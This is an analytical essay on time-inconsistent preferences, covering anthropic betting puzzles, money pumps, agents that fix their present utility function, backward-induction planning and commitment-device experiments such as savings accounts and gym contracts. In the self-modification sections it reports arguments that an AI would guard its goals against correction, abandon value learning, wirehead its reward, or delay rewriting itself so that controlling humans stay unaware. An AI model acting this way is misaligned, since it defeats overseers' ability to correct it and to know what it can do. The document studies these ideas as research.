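When Armstrong (2011) posted the argument on LessWrong in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, a reader called Manfred found a difficulty. Suppose a second coin toss separates the two tails copies, so that one exists on tails-heads and the other on tails-tails. The heads copy exists only on heads-heads, and nobody exists on heads-tails. The three possible copies are still equally likely to exist, but an averaging agent now expects 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), and pays up to 2/3. Armstrong replied by restricting his principle to cases where the possible worlds contain the same numbers of people. That blocks the counterexample, but it is still hard to see why a selfish copy, which doesn't care about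 the other tails copy, should raise its price from 1/2 to 2/3 when that other copy lives in a different possible world instead of the next room.

Wei Dai asked how much a selfish copy that has been told that it is in Room 1 should pay for a different ticket, which pays 1 on *heads*. Armstrong answered that the announcement changes the copy's utility as well as its information.

Before the announcement, the copy considers what it wants to do if it hears "Room 1". If it commits to buying the ticket for x in that event, it will gain 1 − x on heads. On tails, it has an even chance of being in Room 2, where it won't have to pay, so it expects to lose only x/2. The commitment is worth

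0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x/2) = 0.5 − 0.75x,

so the copy would commit to paying any price below 2/3. After the announcement, it no longer counts the possibility of being in Room 2. It now loses the full x on tails, the ticket is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 0.5 − x, and it will pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong draws the contrast with averaging agents, whose utility function stays the same when they find out who they are. Selfish agents have a problem with precommitment, and if they break their commitments, he says, a trader may be able to pump money out of them.

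His figures are enough to build such a pump. A trader charges each copy 0.04 for a contract under which the copy will buy the heads ticket for 0.60 if it is in Room 1. Before the announcement, the copy values the contract at 0.05, so it signs. After the announcement, a copy in Room 1 buys the ticket for 0.60 as agreed, but now values it at only 0.50, so it sells the ticket back for 0.52. It loses 0.12 in total, however the coin landed. A copy in Room 2 loses the 0.04 it paid for the contract. As with the earlier pumps, an agent that expected the trader to return to buy back the ticket would refuse to sign.

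Wei Dai thought these problems counted against the whole treatment of selfish agents, and he added a case without any copying. Someone tosses a coin that a hundred people from the street can't see, then tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should be willing to pay up to 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads. But suppose a selfish agent averages only over the people it might be, which here means those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x, then on heads there are 99 such people, who gain 1 − x on average, and on tails there is one, who loses x. So the agent will pay no more than 1/2. It would learn from evidence only when the evidence showed that it couldn't be in some possible world. In an infinite universe, where someone somewhere sees every possible result, it would never learn anything.

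Armstrong replied that an agent averaging over all hundred people gets the right answer of 0.99. Wei Dai pointed out that the same method gives 2/3 for the heads ticket in Room 1, which contradicts Armstrong's figure of 1/2 for the selfish copy. Averaging over the people one might be preserves that figure but gives the wrong answer in the street case. Armstrong finally suggested that an agent who averages only over people who heard "heads" must also take into account that hearing "heads" is more likely if the coin landed heads.

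That suggestion points to a way to avoid the shift, at least for the ticket. Suppose a copy gives heads a probability of 1/2 and splits the rest equally, with 1/4 for being in Room 1 on tails and 1/4 for being in Room 2. If it learns that it is in Room 1, it can rule out Room 2 and rescale the other probabilities, which raises heads to 2/3. It will then pay up to 2/3 for the heads ticket, the same price it would have committed to beforehand. A copy that starts by treating the three positions as equally likely ends up giving heads a probability of 1/2 and will pay up to 1/2, as it had always intended to do in Room 1. Armstrong's selfish copy shifts because it keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout and lets the announcement change its utilities instead.

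The two-room example has no such remedy. It involves only a transfer from one copy to the other, not a bet on how the world is, so no assignment of probabilities will make a selfish copy pay 1 once it knows it is in Room 1. The example is therefore stronger evidence that selfishness itself can be unstable.

The earlier, wider concern is not necessarily the better guide. Armstrong discusses Adam and Eve, who have an even chance of producing trillions of trillions of descendants or none. One coupon pays the couple if they have no descendants, and another pays them the same amount if they do. A selfish Adam who knows who he is values the two equally. But suppose everyone starts life fully rational and ignorant of their own identity. A selfish newborn would then prefer the first coupon, because if there are no descendants, the newborn must be Adam or Eve and will be paid, whereas if there are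 descendants, the newborn is almost certainly one of them and will get nothing.

Even with only 998 descendants, the newborn would value the "no descendants" coupon at 500 times the other. It would therefore commit to giving up an even chance of a pound for an even chance of a penny if it turned out to be Adam. Armstrong distinguishes agents that really go through a stage of not knowing who they are from agents that only keep the commitments they would have made in one. The copies in the two rooms really were ignorant and both stood to gain, but it is less clear why Adam should defer to an ignorant self that never existed.

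### When part of a lottery is settled

An agent's preferences can also shift after news even when it already knows who it is. Armstrong connects his consistency principle to the axiom of independence, one of the standard conditions for representing an agent as maximizing expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is. He notes that agents who violate the axiom are inconsistent once part of a lottery has been resolved.

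For example, an agent ranks gambles by their average payout but adds 10 when the payout is certain, because it likes certainty. It enters a draw with a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where it can take 30 for certain or an 80% chance of 45. If it doesn't reach the second round, it gets nothing. Before the draw, neither plan offers certainty. Planning to take the 30 is worth 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, and planning to gamble is worth 0.25 × 0.8 × 45 = 9, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it reaches the second round, the 30 is certain and worth 40 to it, while the gamble is worth 36, so it takes the 30.

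The agent knew that it would choose only if it went through, so its plan already took into account what it learns by reaching the second round. A trader can again profit. Before the draw, the agent pays 1 for a lock that will force it to gamble, and if it goes through, it pays 3 to remove the lock. It then ends up with 26 instead of 30. If it is eliminated, it ends up with −1 instead of 0.

An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't change its preference in this way. It values each plan at 0.25 times the utility of what it will get in the second round, plus 0.75 times the utility of elimination. The second term is the same for both plans, so dropping it after the draw can't reverse their order. The agent that likes certainty compares the plans differently when there is a chance of elimination, so its preference changes when that chance disappears. If it kept counting the 75% chance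 of elimination after surviving the draw, it would keep to its plan, just as a copy in Room 1 would pay if it kept counting the copy in Room 2.

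## The view that the agent should fix its present utility function

An agent that expects its preferences to change can precommit separately on each later choice it would disagree with. If it can rewrite itself, it can deal with all of those choices at once by giving its later self the utility function it has now.

### The argument and its exceptions

Call the agent's present function U_0, and the function it will otherwise have later U_1. The agent ranks whole histories by U_0. Where the two functions disagree about the best option, a later self with U_1 will choose one that U_0 ranks lower. A later self that still had U_0 would choose the one that U_0 ranks highest. Therefore

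E[U_0 | the later self uses U_0] ≥ E[U_0 | the later self uses U_1].

The left side is greater if the two selves might choose differently, and the agent should then rewrite itself as long as doing so loses less utility than the difference between the two sides. Caplin and Leahy's agent would gain nothing by rewriting itself, because its utility functions differ only in how they weigh the past against the present, and so both selves would make the same choices.

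Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this reasoning to artificial agents and concluded that almost any AI able to improve itself will protect its utility function from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Everything the agent did from then on would be a disaster by its original standard. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he predicted that a chess robot would resist even being made to enjoy checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. More recently, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) listed the preservation of final goals among the aims that writers commonly expect of almost any capable agent.

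Under this view, an agent will choose whichever later function leads to the best results by its present one, and this is usually the same function. Omohundro gave three exceptions. An agent might want its stored function to have a particular value, and so would write that value in. It might delete a part of its function that it never expected to use, to save storage. Or it might want to influence someone else, an exception he credits to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival can reduce the agent's utility by 10, and retaliating would reduce it by another 3 and recover nothing. The agent wouldn't retaliate, so the rival attacks. If the agent gives itself a desire for revenge even at a loss, and lets the rival see it, the rival may stay away, which leaves the agent 10 better off by its original function.

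Omohundro later added cases in which hardship might lead a system to accept changes to its goals. A system that has run out of money might let an advertiser pay to change its goals, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of the old ones if the alternative was destruction.

### Wei Dai's third function

Omohundro's agents mostly guard against changes from outside. The agent in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* has a function that changes if everyone leaves it alone. Its instruction stays the same, but each birth or death changes the ranking that the instruction produces. To preserve its ranking, the agent has to change the instruction. Wei Dai expected it to do so as soon as it noticed the problem, and to adopt a third function:

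U″(w) = the sum of w's utilities according to everyone who existed at time T0,

where T0 is the date of the rewriting. The agent now counts the same people for ever. If it rewrites itself while Alice is alive and before Bob's birth, it still counts Alice after her death and never counts Bob, except through Alice's concern for him. The woman who wanted a burial will get one, and the agent no longer needs to pay the undertaker in advance.

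The same thing would happen with Stuart Armstrong's rule for the tribe without industry, which has the AI serve the tribe's present preferences and later switch to the tribe's new ones. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Justin Shovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately rewriting itself to serve only the tribe's present preferences. Armstrong had already conceded that the rule didn't work as he had hoped.

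### Which score the agent maximizes

Mitchell Porter replied to Wei Dai that an agent would have to be badly programmed to adopt U″. If U′ is a function that varies with time, U″ assigns a different value to the same future, so an agent that wants to maximize U′ has no obvious reason to replace it. Whether Porter is right depends on what the agent is trying to maximize.

Suppose an agent scores outcomes from 0 to 10 and will choose between outcomes a and b tomorrow. Today's utility function, U_0, scores a at 8 and b at 3, while tomorrow's, U_1, scores a at 2 and b at 9. Today the agent can leave itself unmodified, fix U_0 in place, or install a function that scores every outcome at 10. The last three columns of the table show how well each of these choices does for three kinds of agent.

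| What the agent does today | Choice tomorrow | Value by today's ranking | Score its later self will give | Sum of U_0 and U_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves itself alone | b | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Fixes U_0 | a | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Installs a function that gives everything 10 | a or b | 8 or 3 | 10 | 10 or 12 |

An agent that maximizes today's ranking gains 5 by fixing U_0. An agent that wants the highest score from its later self, whatever function that self has, loses 1 by fixing U_0 and does best by making itself impossible to disappoint. An agent that adds up the two scores prefers b today and will still prefer b tomorrow. It has no disagreement with its later self to remove, and fixing U_0 would cost it 2. (This assumes that it adds the scores its original functions would give. If it counted the scores it would really give after rewriting itself, it too would be tempted by the function that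 gives everything 10.)

Only an agent that always decides by its current ranking clearly gains by making its present utility function permanent. Wei Dai's argument holds for that agent, and Porter's objection holds for one that adds up scores over time. Wei Dai defined U′ by who exists "at the time of decision", which fits the first agent better.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves similar results in a more general model. At every step, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, discounted by a factor of γ for each step into the future.

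What they call a *realistic* agent predicts how a rewrite would affect its later choices, and judges those choices by its present function. It may rewrite itself, but only in ways that keep it acting as its original function recommends in every situation it actually reaches. A *hedonistic* agent judges each step by the function it will have by then. It does best by installing a function that always returns 1, which gives it a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this, and then has no reason to play well. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but doesn't realise that a rewrite would change its later choices. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting and may damage itself by accident. Omohundro's argument holds only for an agent that foresees the effects of rewriting and judges them by its present function.

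The proof also assumes that the agent's environment doesn't respond when the agent rewrites its utility function, so it doesn't cover cases where adopting a taste for revenge would deter a rival. An earlier proof, in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumes a constant discount rate. Its conclusion that an agent won't modify its discounting therefore doesn't apply to an agent that discounts hyperbolically, which has a reason to modify it.

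Everitt and colleagues mention a case closer to Wei Dai's. Some designers want an AI to start with a provisional utility function and revise it as it learns what people value. A realistic agent of this kind would want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because every revision is a change for the worse by its provisional function. It would also resist designers who discovered that they had given it the wrong function, because its reason for protecting its function applies whether the function is good or bad.

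### A person with two discount rates

Armstrong looked at what fixing the present function would do to someone more like a human. In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), a person receives two kinds of reward, a long-term one, L, and a short-term one, S, such as the pleasure of food or drugs. At turn t the person maximizes

R_t = the sum over τ = 0, 1, 2, … of (γ_l^τ × L_{t+τ} + γ_s^τ × S_{t+τ}),

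where τ is the number of turns ahead, and γ_s is smaller than γ_l, so that short-term rewards lose their value faster with distance. Because the two rates differ, the balance between the rewards shifts as they come closer.

Let γ_l be 0.95 and γ_s be 0.5, and suppose that in five turns the person will choose between exercise, worth 2 units of L, and a cake, worth 3 units of S. The exercise is now worth 0.95^5 × 2 = 1.55 and the cake 0.5^5 × 3 = 0.09, so the person plans to exercise. Five turns later, neither option is discounted, so the exercise is worth 2 and the cake 3, and the person eats the cake.

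Armstrong's first remedy is to freeze the reward at R_0. The person will then exercise, but the weight of short-term pleasures keeps shrinking every turn. After five turns a unit of L counts as much as 25 units of S, and after ten turns as much as 613. Armstrong objects that this almost entirely destroys one of the person's sources of reward. His second remedy is to give both rewards the same discount rate, but then the cake outweighs the exercise by 3 to 2 however far in the future they are, so the person plans from the start never to exercise.

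The third remedy is for people who regard their indulgences as quirks they want to keep, rather than as sins they would be glad to lose. Armstrong suggests looking at what following R_t leads to in typical circumstances, then designing a consistent function that produces about the same mixture of pleasures more efficiently.

Vanessa Kosoy commented that freezing the reward "seems like the correct answer by definition". An agent that follows R and has to design a new agent now will rate a design that follows R above the others. Someone replying to her under *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* wasn't sure, because R_t looked to them like a description made up after the fact, which need not correspond to whatever causes people's decisions. They thought it may therefore be too inaccurate to guide people who want to change their values.

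Kosoy is right if R_0 is what the person wants. In that case the lost pleasures are no objection, since R_0 gives a pleasure ten turns away a weight of only 0.001. But a person who pictures the frozen life and finds it bleak already cares about something that R_0 leaves out, and freezing R_0 would make that omission permanent. An artificial agent can know what it is freezing if its designers wrote down its utility function. For a human, the formula is a guess based on inconsistent behaviour.

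### An artificial agent that can pay for consistency

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) that foresees changes in its own preferences and may be able to prevent them. They assume it is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that at any one time it can compare all its options, rank them without circularity, and choose the best. An agent can meet this definition at every moment and still have preferences today that conflict with its preferences tomorrow. They expect such conflicts if the agent's utility function emerges unplanned or comes from human preferences, because few ways of discounting the future avoid them.

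Their agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent wants to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

To keep its Monday preferences, the agent changes the divisor to 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two sums are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits. Miller and Yampolskiy do not say how much the agent should give up to make this change, but their example implies a limit. By Monday's standard, the change raises the value of what the agent will get from 8 to 10, so on Monday it should be willing to give up anything worth less than 2.

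The example works less well if the sums are money because, as they point out, an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At any ordinary rate it would choose the 30 on both days, and borrow if it wanted to spend on Tuesday. It could still change its mind about when to consume its resources, and their general formula concerns consumption.

They base the case for rewriting on Omohundro's third exception, which is that an agent may change its utility function to make others behave better, for example by giving itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail. An agent's later selves are in some sense other agents, so the exception can also apply to them. They add that the agent can't simply accept what its later self will do, because if it preferred its later self's preferences, it would already have them.

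That last step doesn't always follow. As someone points out in the forum thread *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, an agent may care now about its future self's satisfaction. It can then let its later self decide without sharing that self's preferences. Suppose that on Monday the agent adds to its own value for each option k times the value its Tuesday self will give that option. Taking the 16 is now worth 8 + 16k and waiting is worth 10 + 15k, so the agent will leave the choice to its Tuesday self if k is more than 2, but will still rewrite itself if k is less than 2.

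An agent that would gain from fixing its utility function may still not do so. Its creators may have blocked the change, or it may dislike being modified. It may also have other ways to bind its later self. For example, it could make that self less intelligent or corrupt its information, so that the later self does better to trust the old plan than to make a new one. This works badly if the later self will face more situations than the earlier one can foresee and give instructions for. Fixing the utility function avoids this problem because a later self with the right function can work out what to do.

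The agent may also postpone the change. If it rewrites itself while humans still control it, they could learn that it is able to depart from the purposes they gave it. An AI racing to claim distant resources has another reason to wait, because the universe is expanding and any time it spends on something else puts some of those resources permanently out of reach.

Delay affects what the agent preserves, because it will fix whatever ranking it has when it acts. If the agent in the example waits until Tuesday's choice, it will fix Tuesday's ranking and take the 16. A delay of a few nanoseconds makes almost no difference to weights that change from day to day, but it could matter more to Wei Dai's agent, since a single birth in that time gives it another person to count for ever.

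The new function also depends on a clock, and under the theory of relativity, clocks that move differently or are in different gravitational fields measure different amounts of time. A later self that disliked its instructions might travel near the speed of light, or close to a black hole, to change its value of m. A copy sent to another solar system could return with different preferences from the original. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers to choose a function that is consistent from the start, if they have the choice.

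### The arbitrary date

Wei Dai didn't recommend the utility function he predicted the agent would adopt. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, he asked whether the preferences of those who happen to be alive at some arbitrary moment should shape the whole future of the universe, and he presumed that a utilitarian wouldn't want this. An agent that rewrites itself the day before Bob's birth will never count him directly, but if it waits until the day after, it will always count him as much as Alice. The argument for rewriting applies on both days, so it gives an outsider no reason to prefer either day.

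The date isn't arbitrary to the agent, because its present utility function is the only one it can decide by. This explains why the agent would fix U_0, but it doesn't show that U_0 is worth fixing. A designer who thinks Bob's interests matter should object to U′ itself, before the agent can make its ranking permanent.

Several commenters were content with the outcome. One, wedrifid, answered Wei Dai's question with a plain yes and noted that many living people have altruistic preferences that could extend to future agents. Another, jimmy, wanted the AI to give other people exactly as much weight as he does. Kutta argued that present people already care deeply about their future selves and future people, so adding anything further would be as arbitrary as adding the goals of a random machine.

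How far this protects later people depends on how many living people care about them and how much. Alice, on her own, had to value Bob's satisfaction at more than half her own before the agent would plant his orchard. In a crowd, small concerns add up. If each of a thousand people values everyone else's satisfaction, born or unborn, at a tenth of their own, then U″ gives a newcomer a weight of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 and each of the thousand a weight of 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. But if they care half as much about unborn strangers as about living ones, the newcomer's weight falls to 50, and it stays at about half a living person's weight however large the crowd grows. The reply is therefore weak unless the living are impartial between present and future strangers. Full impartiality, however, would also bring back U's reward for creating people who are easy to please.

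A fixed function can also exclude preferences that living people will develop later. LauraABJ, another commenter, worried that an AI that served only the preferences of today's unaltered humans would leave no room for growth. But she also feared the alternative, because she expected that if people could keep changing their preferences and the AI kept following them, they would end up "wire-headed", with machines stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. A friend of hers had been addicted to heroin and had known that he was dying, but hadn't cared as long as he could get more.

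Another reader, mattnewport, thought people would use such a power to resist temptation, since he saw far more books on dieting than on being content to be fat. If he is right, people already want to have different preferences, and an AI that had fixed their present preferences would help them make that change, but not a later change that they don't yet want.

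## The view that the agent should plan around its later preferences

An agent that can't or doesn't want to rewrite itself can act as a sophisticated chooser, treating its later preferences like any other fact about the future. According to He and Zhou, this is the rational course for someone who foresees the conflict and has no useful way to bind themselves.

### Working back from the last choice

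Economists who study this kind of planning treat one person as a series of selves, one for each moment of decision, each with the utility function the person has at that moment. The planner first works out what the last self would choose in every situation it could face, then uses that to work out what the self before it would choose, and so on back to the present, a method called backward induction. The present self then chooses the best plan that no later self would abandon.

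*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. Suppose someone has to write a report by the end of Saturday, and it will take 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. The person is present-biased, so they multiply effort made today by a factor b, here 2, and count later effort at face value.

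| Day of the decision | Writing it on Thursday looks like | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Friday | – | 3 | 2.25 |
| Saturday | – | – | 4.5 |

On Thursday, a naive agent sees Friday as the least burdensome day to write the report, so it puts the report off. On Friday, Saturday looks less burdensome, so it waits again and ends up with a burden of 2.25. A sophisticated agent reasons backward from Saturday, when it would have no choice but to write the report. It sees that on Friday it would rather wait for Saturday, so it rules out Friday. On Thursday, the burden of writing the report that day looks like 2 and the burden of writing it on Saturday looks like 2.25, so it writes the report on Thursday, at an actual burden of 1.

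The same method works when the change has nothing to do with delay. The agent that counts only living people uses it to settle on u and then y if it can't bind itself before Bob's birth.

### How much foresight is worth

Kleinberg and colleagues generalise the example to any task with a finite number of steps. They draw the task as a network in which each node is a situation and each arrow is a step with a cost. At every node, a sophisticated agent multiplies the cost of the next step by b and adds the true cost of the route that its later selves will take from there. They measure the agent's performance by the total true cost, without the multiplier.

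A sophisticated agent's total cost is provably at most b times that of the lowest-cost route, however large the network. The proof works back from the goal, assuming at each node that the bound holds at every later node. The agent could take the first step of the lowest-cost route, which would look b times as costly as it is. By assumption, its later selves would then incur at most b times the lowest remaining cost, so the whole option appears to cost at most b times the lowest total. The route the agent chooses appears to cost no more than this, and its actual cost is never higher than its apparent cost, so the bound holds at this node too.

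A naive agent has no such protection. If the effort needed to write the report grows by half every day and the last possible day is ten days away, the naive agent puts it off every time and spends 57.7 units of effort, while the sophisticated agent writes it on the first day for 1 unit. An agent with partial foresight may not be protected either. If it overestimates its bias, believing it to be b′, it spends at most b′ times the minimum effort, but if it underestimates its bias even slightly, it can do as badly in the worst case as an agent that ignores the bias.

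Foresight also has some odd effects. Suppose the first stage of a project costs 3 today, and the second costs 3 tomorrow or 5 the day after. The agent has b = 2 and continues only while the reward for finishing is at least as large as the perceived cost.

Raising the reward from 9 to 10 stops the agent from starting the project, because a later self could then delay the second stage. With a reward of 9, the agent knows that on the third day it would see the 5 as 10 and give up, so it can't put off the second stage until then. Today the project looks like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and the agent starts. With a reward of 10, it would be willing to finish on the third day, so tomorrow it would put off the second stage. Today the project therefore looks like 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, which is more than the reward, and the agent refuses to start.

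Foresight can do much more damage when the agent is collecting rewards than when it is taking losses. Suppose a prize almost doubles every day for five days, and the agent can take it once. Each day, the agent counts that day's prize at twice its value.

| Day | Prize | How it looks if taken that day | How the next day's prize looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.61 |
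| 3 | 3.61 | 7.22 | 6.86 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 13.72 | 13.03 |
| 5 | 13.03 | 26.06 | – |

On day 4 the agent would take the prize instead of waiting. Knowing this, it would take the prize on day 3, and therefore on day 2, and therefore on day 1, so it gets 1. A naive agent believes until day 4 that it will wait for the 13.03, then takes 6.86. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, whereas a sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as the network grows. So planning around one's later preferences isn't safe in general, even for an agent that predicts them perfectly.

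### Equilibrium among one person's selves

He and Zhou describe the outcome of this planning as an equilibrium, by analogy with games between different people. A strategy specifies an action for every time and situation. It is an equilibrium if no self would prefer to depart from it, given that all later selves follow it.

When there is a last period, backward induction finds such a strategy. Otherwise, one has to guess a strategy, work out each self's best response to it, and check whether those responses together form the strategy one guessed. Several strategies may pass this test, or none, as in a problem He and Zhou cite about when to stop a process.

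Some equilibria give the agent very little guidance. Suppose someone has 100 units to consume over three days. If a strategy fixes the amount for each day, even 90, 5 and 5 is an equilibrium, because a first self that expects the other two to consume 5 each has exactly 90 left for itself. This is why He and Zhou prefer strategies that respond to the situation, for example by giving each self a share of whatever remains. The first self can then consume less and leave its successors more.

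A similar difficulty arises for someone who can sell a house at any moment. If every later self would sell at once, waiting delays the sale by only an instant, so the present self has no reason to wait. Selling immediately is therefore always what He and Zhou call a "mild" equilibrium, however much all the selves might gain by waiting. Some researchers respond by looking for the mild equilibrium that is best for every self at every moment.

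A person can get stuck in a bad equilibrium because each self distrusts the next. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* gives the example of Dean, who would get more work done if he went to bed early. He stays up because he doesn't believe tomorrow's Dean would work hard even after a good night's sleep.

Giving up smoking can have the same structure. Suppose a day without cigarettes causes that day's self 2 units of discomfort and brings it 3 units of better health, but the health benefit comes only if the next day is smoke-free too. If each self expects the next to smoke, abstaining is worth −2, so each self smokes. If each expects the next to abstain, abstaining is worth 1, so each self abstains. Both patterns are equilibria, and in both every self is right about its successor. If there is a known last day, smoking every day is the only equilibrium. The last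 self gains nothing from abstaining, so it smokes, which means the self before it gains nothing from abstaining either, and so on back to the first day.

In the post's own formal example, all the selves share a single reward function, yet each keeps to an inferior pattern because it expects its successors to punish any departure forever. The post questions whether they would carry out that threat after a departure. The distrust among the smoker's selves doesn't depend on a threat, so it is harder to dispel by argument. But a device that guaranteed abstinence on a single later day would be enough, because the self before that day would then gain 1 by abstaining, and so would every earlier self.

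### Ways to bind a later self

The devices people use for this are outside the agent, unlike a rewritten utility function. The simplest removes an option. In the prize example, removing the option to collect on day 4 would make the agent wait for day 5, and knowing this, it would also wait on every earlier day. On day 1, having that option removed would be worth about 5.5 to the agent.

Kleinberg and colleagues show how much removing options can help in general. For any k above 2, removing at most a fraction 2/k of the arrows in a network can guarantee the agent at least 1/n^k of the best reward, where n is the number of nodes and is larger than b. With k = 20, removing a tenth of the arrows guarantees 1/n^20. This is far better than an exponential loss when n is large, but for an agent with b = 2 it improves on the worst case without any removal only when the network has more than about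 145 nodes. Adding shortcuts past the temptations guarantees more, at 1/(bn) of the best reward, which is 1/200 for b = 2 and a network of 100 nodes.

Removing an option works only if the agent knows in advance which option will tempt it and has no easy substitute for that option. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) describe a savings account they designed for a bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a total, and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it. The researchers point out that a client with a target total could borrow the missing amount for five minutes and withdraw everything, though they found no sign that anyone did. Removing an option can also hurt the agent if circumstances change, so the bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area.

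A penalty leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. It must be larger than what the later self would gain by giving in. The hyperbolic agent that prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow values the 110 at 91.7, so it will wait only if the penalty for taking the 100 is more than 8.3. If it underestimates its impatience and sets a penalty of 5, it will take the 100 anyway and end up with 95 instead of the 100 it would have had without a penalty. Something like this may have happened in a field experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, in which low-income savers chose their own instalment plans and the penalties for missing instalments. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of the savers defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to their plans.

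A deadline rules out every later date, but someone has to enforce it, and it has to fall on the right day. Suppose the report is due on Friday instead of Saturday. The naive agent now loses 1.5 units of utility instead of 2.25. But the sophisticated agent loses 1.5 instead of 1. It used to write the report on Thursday because it expected that it would otherwise wait until Saturday. Now it waits, because it knows it will write the report on Friday. A Thursday deadline would be best, but the agent would have to set it by Wednesday, since on Thursday it prefers to wait.

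The agent can also hand the money to a third party, who must be honest and unwilling to give it back early. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* describes an account for smokers that refunded their savings after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. The bank in the Philippines sold its clients locked savings boxes and kept the keys. Of the 202 clients who opened an account, 167 bought a box. The boxes were easy to break, so the barrier was mostly psychological.

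### Savings accounts and gym contracts

Ashraf and colleagues tested their account in a randomised trial with 1,777 existing or former clients of the bank. They offered the account to some, arranged visits to encourage others to save in the ordinary way, and used the rest as a control group. The locked account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it had no financial advantage. Of the 710 clients offered it, 28.4% accepted.

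After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, or about 81% of their average savings there before the trial. This estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level, and the offer's average advantage over the encouraging visit is not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the share of clients who increased their savings, because a few large savers affect that measure less. The offer made clients 10 percentage points more likely to increase their savings than the control group, and 6 points more likely than the group that received only encouragement. Half of the locked accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos.

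Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked each member to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer never pays more, so a member who takes it seems to want a push to exercise. About half (49%) took it, compared with 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. The 12-visit incentive increased visits by an average of 3.5 among members who received it at random.

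The researchers then offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. A plan to control one's own behavior can hardly explain both choices. The researchers checked whether members had confused the two contracts or stopped paying attention, and neither explained the result.

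The researchers also estimated that members who took the contracts were worse off by an average of $7.91 with the 8-visit contract, $18.69 with the 12-visit contract and $10.51 with the 16-visit contract. Many missed the threshold and forfeited the money. Others put off going and then crowded their visits into the end of the month. Paying everyone a small sum for each visit would have raised attendance by as much and done more good. These figures depend on the model and on one gym over four weeks, and the researchers don't claim that the figures hold for other kinds of contract.

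The same model suggests why the members did badly. By its estimates, they valued later benefits at 0.55 of immediate ones but believed they would value them at 0.84. In the terms of the report example, their b was about 1.8 and they thought it was about 1.2. They therefore underestimated their bias, and the bound on a sophisticated agent's losses doesn't cover agents who do that.

Some evidence suggests that a commitment can affect behavior after it ends. In *Physical activity after commitment lotteries*, a trial at six company gyms, lottery winners could claim their prizes only if they had met their attendance goals. Over the following half-year, people who had been in both the weekly lotteries and a longer one met their goals less often than before, but still more often than the control group. People who had been in only the weekly lotteries did no better than the control group.

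### What taking a commitment shows

People who pay to restrict their options presumably expect to change their minds, and the savings trial gives this some support. Before the offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients hypothetical questions about receiving money now or later. Women who were impatient about the near future but patient about the distant future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this too is significant only at the 10% level. The effect for men was small and not significant.

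But people may accept a commitment for other reasons. Some may misjudge its value or feel pressure to agree. Mistakes alone can inflate demand. If 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistaken, 14% will take it. Some savers may also want to keep money from their relatives, which is a conflict between people rather than between selves. *Conquering the inner couch potato* reports that people often used precommitment in laboratory tasks involving effort and delay, but a model in which they were raising their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they expected their willpower to fail.

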